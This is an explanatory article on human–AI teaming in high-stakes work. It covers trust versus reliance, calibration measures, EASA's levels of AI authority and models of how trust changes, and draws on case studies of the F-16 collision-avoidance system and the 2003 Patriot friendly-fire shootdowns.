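# Human–AI teams in high-stakes work: trust, explanations and mutual adaptation

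## Trust, reliance and the ways of dividing work between people and AI

Human–AI teaming means organising work so that people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems complete a task together. Radiologists read scans on which software has outlined suspicious areas, and programmers check code that an AI agent has written and run. Pilots and military staff work with systems that recommend actions or carry them out. In all these jobs a person has to decide, often under time pressure, when to follow the system and when to overrule it, and a wrong decision either way can be expensive or fatal.

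From the 1970s, engineers and psychologists in human factors studied how people worked with autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, and much of the vocabulary used for human–AI teams comes from their work. A person with an AI will not necessarily outperform either alone, though designers often assume so. In the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* (2022), a committee advising on military AI accepted that assumption only if people can predict what the system will do, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its input and control it in time. Pooled experiments also suggest that such gains are far from automatic.

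### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In ordinary speech, "trust" covers both a feeling and an act. Lee and See separated the two in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review whose definition later reviews still use. Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour: following the system's advice or leaving a task to it. Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs under the conditions in which people use it. Wisniewski and colleagues illustrate the steps from trust to reliance with a car's navigation system. Trust is the driver's attitude that the system is likely to get them there on time. An intention to follow the suggested route grows out of that trust, and reliance begins when the driver takes the turning.

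Lee and See borrowed this sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a thing shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to use. Someone who trusts a system but trusts their own skill more may well carry on by hand.

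Lee and See sorted the evidence on which people can base their trust in a system into performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A record of correct and incorrect answers is evidence about performance. An explanation of an output is meant to provide evidence about process, in the hope that someone who understands how a system works can estimate how well it will do.

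When people's trust in automation does not match its trustworthiness, they rely on it too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse". Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers, which undermined their benefit.

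Disuse can be a reasonable response to an unreliable alarm. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of checks where there is no fault. Over 100,000 checks, it will sound 99 times for a real fault and 999 times when there is none. A crew that learns to ignore this alarm is responding to its actual record, but will still miss the real faults. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine does not do.

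Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without looking for or heeding contrary evidence, is one cause of misuse. It differs from over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong. Experimenters can count instances of over-reliance, but these may or may not result from automation bias. For example, a doctor who carefully checks an AI's mistaken diagnosis and still accepts it has over-relied without showing the bias. A doctor who never checks the AI's diagnoses shows the bias even when the AI is right and no harm results.

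### Calibration, worked through 100 cases

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's trustworthiness. Too much trust can lead to misuse, and too little can lead to disuse. But a person whose overall level of trust is right can still make bad decisions. For example, someone may correctly expect an AI to be right in 80% of cases without knowing which cases it will get wrong.

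For people to rely on a system appropriately, their trust has to rise and fall with its performance. Lee and See used "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and "specificity" for whether that trust is tied to particular functions and moments. A pilot whose trust is specific will leave the autopilot alone at cruise and watch it closely in a mode where it has been erratic.

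Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this case-by-case discrimination. The most familiar measures are over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that people accept, and under-reliance, the share of right advice that they reject. Suppose that an AI advises a person on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80 of them:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
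|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | 72 | 8 |
| AI wrong (20 cases) | 12 | 8 |

The person rejected 8 of the AI's 80 correct recommendations, an under-reliance rate of 10%, and accepted 12 of its 20 wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of 60%. With only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, so the person got 72 plus 8 cases right, or 80%. The AI alone would also have scored 80%, because the person's 16 overrulings corrected 8 errors and introduced 8.

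In a two-answer task, final accuracy always equals the AI's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which the person rightly overrules it, minus the share in which the person wrongly does so. A reviewer therefore improves on the AI only if more than half of the overrulings are correct. (With three or more possible answers the bar is higher, because someone can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one.)

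How often people accept an AI's advice is a poor guide to whether they accept the right advice, even when they seem almost perfectly calibrated because they accept it about as often as it is correct. The person in the example accepts 84 of 100 recommendations from an AI that is right 80 times, and could finish with any score from 64% to 96%. The score is 64% if the person accepts all 20 errors and rejects 16 correct answers, and 96% if all 16 rejections fall on errors. Measuring reliance this way also requires known correct answers, and some researchers think calibration is the wrong goal for open-ended decisions that have none.

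### Who judges first, and who can act

The rates in the table depend on the person, the AI and the teaming architecture, which sets who handles which cases, who judges first, what each sees of the other's work and who can overrule whom. Most systems in use follow one of four arrangements.

- The AI advises first. A doctor opens a scan on which software has already marked a likely tumour, and agrees or disagrees.
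- The person judges first. A loan officer records a decision, then sees the model's estimate and may revise.
- The AI sorts the cases. Software clears the plainly normal X-rays by itself and passes the rest to a radiologist, a rule that researchers call deferral.
- The person supervises an AI that acts. A pilot watches a system manage the aircraft's speed and can take the throttle back.

Each way of dividing the work has a weakness. If the AI gives its advice first, the person saves time but has no independent view to compare it with. If the person judges first, they keep that independent view, but every case takes an extra step, including the easy ones. If the AI sorts the cases, nobody looks at the ones it has closed, and mistakes among them are found only through audits or later harm. A person who supervises the AI has to monitor it, and Parasuraman and Riley list several things that affect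 how well people do this, including their workload, how reliable and consistent the automation is, and how conspicuously it displays its state.

An older scheme, proposed by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens in 2000, divides automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. If there is a storm on a flight path, one system might gather the radar returns, another predict where the storm will move, a third propose a new route and a fourth fly it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so an aircraft may sense the weather fully automatically but leave the choice of route entirely to the pilot. Which stages are automated also affects what a person can check. A pilot can compare a proposed route with others, but cannot easily notice a storm that the radar system left off the screen.

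The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's aviation regulator, grades AI by how much authority it has. In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA set out three levels, each in two parts:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the person with information | Decides and carries out every action |
| 1B, cognitive assistance | Supports the choice of decision or action | Decides and carries out every action |
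| 2A, cooperation | Acts within a division of tasks fixed in advance, to help the person reach their own goal | Oversees, and can override at any time |
| 2B, collaboration | Works towards a shared goal, with tasks changing hands in real time | Oversees, and can override at any time |
| 3A, advanced automation | Decides and acts | Monitors remotely as a safeguard |
| 3B, advanced automation | Decides and acts | Has no part in the operation |

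EASA called Level 2 as a whole "human-AI teaming". In its example of Level 2B, the AI controls speed during a descent, using the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim and stays off the throttle. The two can exchange tasks as conditions change, but only one of them performs a given task at a time. The person remains accountable for the operation at Level 2. EASA expects that the transfer of authority at Level 3 will require rethinking accountability.

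EASA's wording for Level 2 has since changed. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, reporting on a rule proposal of November 2025, still called Level 2 human-AI teaming. In June 2026 the agency published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3. The accompanying notice (EASA, 2026) described Level 2 as "human-AI cooperation and collaboration" and invited comments until 12 August. The document was still a proposal in September, when EASA (2026) summarised the scheme for Asian and Pacific regulators. That summary again describes Level 2 as cooperation or collaboration, and it includes a Level 0 for AI that processes information in the background with no direct user and no link to a decision. According to a blog post on the proposed text, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the text keeps "human-AI teaming" only as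 another name for Level 2B. The person's power to override at Level 2 has not changed.

EASA's levels do not specify whether the person or the AI judges first. Level 1 includes both systems that advise before the doctor or pilot has formed a view and systems that advise only after that person has recorded a judgement, although people may rely on the two quite differently.

### Teammate or tool

People who call a level of automation "teaming" take a side, perhaps without meaning to, in a long-running dispute. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that designers should drop the word. He warned that designers may be unable to deliver an AI teammate, however appealing the idea, and that users may be misled and disappointed. He preferred terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the system serves a person's goals and that the person stays in control.

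The National Academies committee saw merit in this argument but disagreed with it. It defined a team as members who depend on one another in pursuing a common goal. Search-and-rescue dogs can be teammates under this definition, but a soldier's helmet or map cannot, however much the soldier relies on it. People who each report separately to an officer are not a team either. The committee saw no reason to exclude an AI system that has some autonomy and whose work is interdependent with that of the others. It conceded that the AI of 2022 fell substantially short of an effective teammate, and valued the term partly because it gives designers a standard to work towards. It also denied that teammates must have equal authority. Shneiderman and the committee both want a person in charge, so their practical differences are smaller than they first appear.

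Later researchers have disagreed about how much an AI must understand to be a teammate. Richter and Schwabe (2025) argued that AI can count as a team member even though it lacks human-like shared understanding. Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *AI as Teammate or Tool?*, a review of 24 works on decision support. They concluded that current systems remain largely passive, and that a teammate would have to adapt to its context, support a shared understanding of the task and negotiate with people over who has authority. But decision-support systems are designed to leave the decision to someone else, so this conclusion is weak evidence about AI agents that act on their own.

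A reply from November 2026 rejects the choice between calling AI a "tool" and calling it a "team-mate". According to RC Trust's summary, *Tool or Team-Mate?*, a conference paper by ten researchers separates what a system does, what role people ought to give it, and how people experience it. An assistant may do a colleague's work and feel like a colleague to the people around it, but be unable to bear a colleague's legal or ethical responsibility.

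This seems right, and it resolves much of the disagreement. The committee and Shneiderman can both be correct, because the committee's case rests on what a system does in a group, while his is mostly about what the word "teammate" leads people to expect. EASA's 2024 paper takes a similar approach, using "shared situation awareness" for Level 2B while noting that an AI system has only a representation of the situation. Experiments would have to test whether the word "teammate" makes people more likely to follow a system when it is wrong, and the ten researchers offer a conceptual scheme with no new experimental findings.

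### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure people's trust in a system with rating scales for trust, confidence or perceived usefulness, and measure reliance by recording what people do. Two common measures of reliance are how often a person's decision agrees with the AI and how often the person switches after seeing its advice. Neither accounts for whether the advice was right, as Raees and Papangelis point out, so neither can show whether reliance was appropriate.

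Over-reliance and under-reliance do take account of it, but they have a different flaw. In the same 100 cases, the person might have written down an answer before seeing any advice, and been right in 60 of the 80 cases where the AI was right and in 12 of the 20 where it was wrong. If the person never abandoned an answer that the AI shared, the 72 acceptances of good advice would consist of 60 agreements and 12 corrections, out of 20 chances to be corrected. The 12 acceptances of bad advice would consist of 8 errors that the person and the AI had made independently and 4 right answers that the person gave up.

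In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed measures that count only cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice disagree. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which people who start out right keep their answer despite wrong advice, here 8 of 12, or 67%. The over-reliance figure of 60% now looks less serious, because in 8 of the 12 cases behind it the advice changed nothing. Shared errors also make it less useful to know when to switch, since switching doesn't help if the person and the AI are wrong on the same cases. The National Academies' *Trusting AI Teammates* (2022) quotes the finding that calibration makes no difference when a person and a machine have highly correlated performance.

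These finer measures require people to give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Many workplace systems, however, show their advice at once. Making people commit to an answer first changes how they work, so the results may not carry over to a clinic where the software's marks are on the scan from the start. Other reasons for caution are that 20 of the 22 studies recruited novices and 7 used a simulated AI.

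People's answers to trust questionnaires don't always match their behaviour. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people completed a questionnaire about their general inclination to trust automation, then monitored an automated system. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on this "complacency" scale detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility worth investigating, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. In a more recent study summarised by Samu and colleagues, Cho and colleagues found that AI support made people more accurate at checking the alignment of medical images, while their reported trust stayed the same.

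Trust and reliance diverge partly because trust is an attitude and reliance is an act. People may rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative, or leave a trusted one switched off because they are too busy. Another reason is that a single trust score averages over many cases, and Raees and Papangelis note that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. Distrust may also need its own scale, as the National Academies committee cites evidence that it is related to trust but separate from it. The committee also reports that after highly reliable automation fails, people's trust tends to split into two clusters, and that differences in their general disposition to trust do not explain this split well.

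Behaviour can also mislead. The same committee observes that it may be sensible to leave a task to an AI that does it worse than a person would, if this frees the person for something more important. An experimenter who scored only that task would record over-reliance. Many studies also define trust as reliance or compliance, so they cannot detect cases where trust and behaviour differ.

Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that depends on a person's history with a system, but most of the experiments in the 2026 review measure reliance one interaction at a time, and few track how it develops.

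## How trust follows experience: a simulated plant and the F-16's collision avoidance system

In experiments published between 1992 and 1996, the human-factors researchers Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray tracked how trust develops. They put people in charge of a simulated pasteurisation plant, made its automatic controls fail occasionally, and repeatedly asked the operators how much they trusted the controls. Later models still build on this work.

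### The pasteurisation plant

A pasteurisation plant heats a liquid enough to kill germs but not so much that it burns. Muir and Moray simulated a milk plant, and Lee and Moray simulated an orange juice plant. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version of the juice plant, which had a pump for raw juice, a pump for steam, and a heater. Operators could leave the controls on automatic or work them by hand, and they tried to make as much juice as possible without burning it or having to send it through again.

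Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the operators thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly, even an error that made no difference to the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to that component's other functions, but not to separate equipment.

In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, each operator ran the juice plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial, as Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) recount in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*. Faults made the plant deviate from the operator's settings by an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35%. With a 30% fault, someone who set a control to 50 might get about 35 or 65. Some faults were brief and others continued. John Lee (1992) reports in *Trust,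 self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that both kinds affected trust over several trials.

Lee and Moray summarised this pattern in an equation that predicts trust after one trial from what happened in that trial and the one before. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, give the fitted coefficients. With the products multiplied out, the equation is:

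T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T is trust, F is the size of the fault and P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. The full version adds a random term for everything else that affects trust.

- 0.570 T(t−1) carries over 57% of the previous trial's trust. This is the source of its inertia.
- −0.740 F(t) is the immediate cost of a fault. Lee and Moray coded the four fault sizes from 1 to 4, so the largest takes off almost 3 points.
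- +0.296 F(t−1) gives back part of what the previous trial's fault took away. Without it, a fault that had cleared would weigh more heavily on the next rating, through the trust carried over.
- +0.062 P(t) rewards good output. Ten percentage points of performance are worth about 0.6 of a point of trust.
- −0.013 P(t−1) is a small correction, since the carried-over trust already reflects the previous trial's output.

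Suppose the plant has been running without faults at 80% performance, and trust has settled at 9.1. In trial 1 a 30% fault (code 3) strikes and performance drops to 70%. Trust falls to 0.570 × 9.1 − 0.740 × 3 + 0.062 × 70 − 0.013 × 80, or 6.3. What happens next depends on whether the fault clears:

| Trial | Trust if the fault clears after trial 1 | Trust if the fault continues |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 9.1 | 9.1 |
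| 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| Eventually | 9.1 | 4.9 |

After a brief fault, most of the lost trust returns in the next trial and the rest comes back slowly. If the fault continues, trust keeps falling in smaller and smaller steps, then levels off near the middle of the scale. Operators would know the plant was faulty but still trust it somewhat, perhaps because it was still making juice.

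The equation describes one set of people running one plant. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that it doesn't explain why trust should be a simple sum of these quantities, and that it can't be used elsewhere without new definitions of "fault" and "performance". It also predicts a trust score of 11.4, on a scale that stops at 10, for a plant that has run at 100% for long enough. There was, however, an empirical reason for including only recent trials. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding earlier ones did not improve the fit.

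### Trust minus self-confidence

In experiments published in 1994, Lee and Moray also asked operators to rate their confidence in their own manual control. The share of time operators spent in automatic control depended on the difference between their trust in the automation and this self-confidence, on how much they had just used automatic control, and on their standing bias for or against automation. An operator who rates their trust at 6 will tend to take over if they rate their self-confidence at 8, and to leave the controller on if they rate it at 4.

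In Lee's dissertation, a model of this kind accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use of the three automatic controllers. In a further experiment, the same relationship held under different faults, and the individual biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation. Both results mean that a designer can change how much people rely on a system by raising or lowering their self-confidence, without changing the system.

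Gao and Lee later added a threshold to this rule because people rarely split their time between automatic and manual control. The 24 operators in the data they modelled spent nearly all of a trial in one mode. In the model, an operator using automatic control switches to manual only when self-confidence exceeds trust by a set margin, and switches back only when trust exceeds self-confidence by the same margin. Small changes in trust may therefore have no effect until one more fault makes the operator switch to manual control. The model accounted for 74 to 79% of the variance in the four conditions, though Gao and Lee had chosen some of its settings to fit the same data.

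They also noticed that switching a system off can stop people from seeing how well it works. An air traffic controller who doubts a radar display can still watch how it performs, but someone who stops using a photocopier's automatic sorter never finds out that it has been mended, so their distrust can last long after the fault is gone. Operators of the juice plant didn't have this problem because every trial began in automatic mode.

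Trust affects how often people check a system as well as whether they use it. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. In its mathematical model of AI users and developers, which involved no human participants, safe and widely used systems emerge only if penalties for unsafe systems exceed the extra cost of safety and occasional checks are not too burdensome for users. An operator who stops checking after a long run of good trials would be slow to notice the next fault.

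Later work has only partly confirmed Muir and Moray's findings. They had concluded that operators' trust rests at first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee rebuilt their simulated milk plant and repeated the experiment with 12 male students. Dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout, a result also reported in the published version, *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021). The replication did confirm that trust lost to a fault could return after a period without errors. With so few participants, it gives stronger grounds for doubting the three-stage account than for adopting a new one.

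### Trust as a running count

The plant equation gives a fault the same weight on trial 5 as on trial 50. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that instead accumulates each person's experience in two running totals, α for successes and β for failures. It predicts trust as α / (α + β), the mean of a Beta distribution. Each success adds w<sub>s</sub> to α, and each failure adds w<sub>f</sub> to β. The starting totals represent what the person expected before seeing the system at work.

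A person who starts with α = 6 and β = 4 has a trust of 0.60. If each success adds 2 to α and each failure adds 5 to β, one success raises trust to 8/12, or 0.67, while one failure lowers it to 6/15, or 0.40. After long experience the totals might be 60 and 40. Trust is again 0.60, but a success now raises it only to 0.61 and a failure lowers it only to 0.57, so an early failure reduces trust more than a later one.

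Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission, steering four drones while checking their camera images for threats. The drones' threat detection was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, and people rated their trust after every trial. For most participants, the fitted weight on failures was larger than the weight on successes. The model's trust predictions were typically off by 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's equation. To make these predictions, the model needed each person's first ten ratings and then one in every ten.

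People fell into three groups, which the average hid. Most behaved as the model predicts: their trust changed with the drones' record and then settled. Guo and Yang called another group "oscillators", because their trust kept swinging, and a third "disbelievers", because theirs stayed low whatever the drones did. A system that adjusts to its user's trust, such as the table-clearing robot in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), would have to work out which kind of user it has.

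If failures count for more than successes, trust can settle at the wrong level. With a weight of 2 for successes and 5 for failures, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.9 × 2 / (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5), or 0.78, and trust in one that is right 80% of the time settles at 0.62. As estimates of reliability, both are too low, and further experience does not correct them. Weighting failures more heavily may still be sensible where a failure does far more harm than a success does good, since trust is an attitude towards being helped as well as a forecast.

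### Why one error can cost more than one success earns

Part of the asymmetry can be explained without bias. Someone who weighs successes and failures equally, and has seen nine successes and one failure, would estimate a system's reliability at 0.90. One more success raises that estimate to 0.91, while one more failure lowers it to 0.82. The failure changes the estimate nine times as much because it was less expected. A sharp fall in trust after a visible error therefore doesn't by itself show that people are being unreasonable.

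*Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, reports a loss of trust that surprise cannot explain. Participants bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, often their own, in tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. The model outperformed the human forecaster, yet participants who had first watched it make forecasts and seen the results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) describe this fall in trust as larger than Bayesian updating would suggest.

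The participants got the comparison wrong. An imperfect forecaster is still the better choice if the alternative is worse, and Lee and Moray's operators had at least compared the machine with themselves. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people who had not watched an algorithm fail often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The aversion is therefore not a general dislike of algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

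In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (2020), Ewart de Visser and colleagues considered how such reactions change over months of working together. They proposed that a person and a robot build up "relationship equity", a store of goodwill that grows or shrinks as they interact. When there is plenty of it, the person can forgive the robot's mistake, but the same mistake early on, or after several others, may end the cooperation. Guo and Yang's running totals have a similar effect, since a long record makes each new failure matter less, but they count outcomes, whereas relationship equity is an emotional resource.

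The theory also recommends that a robot try to repair trust that has fallen too low, for instance by apologising or explaining what went wrong, and dampen trust that is too high, for example by warning people about its limits before they discover them. Much work on trust repair considers only the first case. An apology changes the person's attitude but not the system's error rate, so it improves calibration only if the person had overreacted. If the error exposed a real weakness, a successful apology would lead the person to rely on the system more than they should. De Visser and colleagues offered a framework and a research agenda, but did not test whether such goodwill builds up over long periods.

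### People who do not update, and people who do not act

All these models assume that people notice a system's results and revise their opinion of it. Biswas and colleagues tested this with 240 people who used a simulated AI assistant for three tasks. The assistant was right 30% of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten trials. In each trial, people chose to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

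The experimenters compared these estimates with a Bayesian benchmark. Where possible, they based the benchmark on what each person had said beforehand about how one correct or incorrect answer would change their mind. On average, people's estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark. People also carried their opinions from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task rating the AI 10 points higher began the next one rating it 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy at grammar did not predict its accuracy with pictures.

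Whether people let the AI answer depended mainly on how accurate they believed it was. The paper contradicts itself on self-confidence, the other half of Lee and Moray's rule. According to its abstract, confident people delegated less than others who had the same beliefs about the AI, but according to its introduction, confidence did not predict delegation once those beliefs were taken into account.

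*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a second analysis of the same data, found that "half as far" is a poor description of what people did. They left their estimate unchanged after 67.3% of trials, and when they did change it, they moved it on average by about 95% of the Bayesian amount. The 95% figure excludes the trials with no change, so it does not show that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention. An unchanged estimate is also ambiguous, because a person whose opinion has shifted slightly may not bother to move a slider from 70 to 72.

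People who never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy in all 30 trials finished about 30 points away from its actual accuracy, compared with 21 points for everyone else. The two groups had started almost equally far off, and the results seen by those who never changed their estimate were no less surprising.

*The Belief Update Gate* distinguishes this failure from a second one, in which a person changes their mind about the AI but keeps using it as before. The remedies would differ. Someone whose opinion never changes might need a running summary of the AI's record, while someone who has lost faith in the AI but still clicks "accept" might need an easier way to do the work without it. The second failure is so far only a possibility, because the analysis did not model belief and delegation together. The first paper found that delegation followed belief on average, but that average could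 hide people who ignored their own opinion, just as the average update hid people who never changed theirs.

### The F-16's last-second pull-up

Raeth and Reising tried to apply the plant equation to a fighter cockpit. They added a term for danger and ran the model through a three-hour ground-attack mission in 12-second steps, although its coefficients came from six-minute trials. No pilots took part, so the curves it produced were untested predictions. Better evidence of pilots' actual trust comes from a system that the US Air Force began installing on its F-16s in 2014.

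The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, stops a working aircraft from flying into the ground. Fighter pilots crash this way when they black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target too long. By the Air Force's count, such crashes caused about a quarter of F-16 losses and three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory developed the system over several decades.

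Auto GCAS continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it. The system monitors the pilot and steps in when the pilot fails, which reverses the usual arrangement of a person supervising automation.

Auto GCAS was built to prevent crashes, but its designers ranked that goal third, after "do no harm" and "do not impede the pilot." "Do no harm" means that the system must not itself put a safe aircraft in danger. "Do not impede" rules out nuisance activations, in which the system takes the controls from a pilot who is alert and about to pull up anyway. F-16 pilots' work includes flying fast and close to the ground, so a system that intervened early would interrupt them constantly. Auto GCAS therefore waits until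 a pilot aware of the danger would already have acted.

Acting later leaves the system less room for error, but it can still save more aircraft if pilots are less likely to turn it off. Suppose an early-acting version would prevent 98% of these crashes when switched on, and a late-acting version 90%. If pilots found the early version so irritating that they turned it off on a third of flights, it would prevent about 65% overall. The late version would prevent 90% as long as pilots left it on.

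In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues studied test pilots' trust in the F-16's collision avoidance system. The pilots' trust depended on the absence of nuisance activations, on training flights that demonstrated the system's reliability, and on a recovery manoeuvre that resembled what a pilot would choose. Pilots can recognise a sensible pull-up even though they cannot inspect the algorithm in the moment.

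Nhut Ho, Lyons and colleagues then interviewed operational F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), which covers the system's first year of use. Pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and kept a healthy scepticism about it. Accounts of pilots it had saved strengthened their trust, and they tended to blame its faults on hardware, which may have protected the reputation of the underlying design. Before the system acts, two chevrons on the pilot's display move towards each other, and the interviews unexpectedly suggested that this cue could change how pilots fly. A pilot who used the chevrons to judge how low it was safe to go would be relying routinely on a system meant as a last resort.

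In 2016 a student pilot training over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and the jet went into a steep dive while the instructor radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up, and the student regained consciousness and flew home. By 2019 the system's backers credited it with saving seven F-16s and eight pilots, and later counts are above ten aircraft. These counts depend on judging that each aircraft would otherwise have crashed, though there is little doubt when the pilot is unconscious in a dive.

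The system's job makes it unusually easy to trust. It only has to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, using physics and a map. When it works, the pilot survives, the flight recorder shows why, and every squadron hears the story. A doctor who accepts an AI's reading of a scan may wait months to learn whether it was right, or never find out. Guo and Yang's model relies on running counts of results, but many AI systems in medicine and planning give their users few results to count.

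The Auto GCAS case also does not test whether people can tell good advice from bad, because the system gives pilots no recommendation to accept or reject. If a pilot is unconscious, their trust does not affect whether the recovery succeeds. Pilots decide whether to leave the system on, whether to override it in the rare seconds when it acts, and whether to fly differently because it is there. The interviews give some evidence on whether pilots flew differently, but they cannot show how often pilots took extra risks, because nobody compared their flying with that of similar pilots in aircraft without the system.

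## Patriot missile batteries and AI-assisted military planning and targeting

On a Patriot battery, the US Army's mobile air defence system, the computer classifies radar tracks as aircraft or missiles, friendly or hostile, and the crew has to notice when a classification is wrong. These roles are reversed in the F-16's collision avoidance system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews did not catch two such errors, and their missiles killed three allied airmen.

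### Two friendly aircraft

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew in its path was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Patriot system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own, and showed the crew the symbol for one. The crew sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

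The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The crew had followed the rules for self-defence, and the board looked for earlier causes. The classification criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed without warning its crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators could not see the wider air picture. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. The board thought that if they had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the operators believed a missile was diving at their radar, so waiting seemed more dangerous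 than firing.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, found that the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gives a fuller account in *Army of None* (2018). Officers' screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because neighbouring radars were interfering with each other, and the officers ordered the launchers from standby to ready. On Scharre's account, this was in effect an order to fire, which nobody had intended, because the battery was in automatic mode, in which the computer fires unless someone stops it.

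In 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had done well against its main threat, engaging nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. But its designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks, and in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 batteries. This created millions of chances for a battery to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even an error rate of one in a million would have produced several false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. A crew that trusts every alarm from such a system will eventually shoot down a friendly aircraft.

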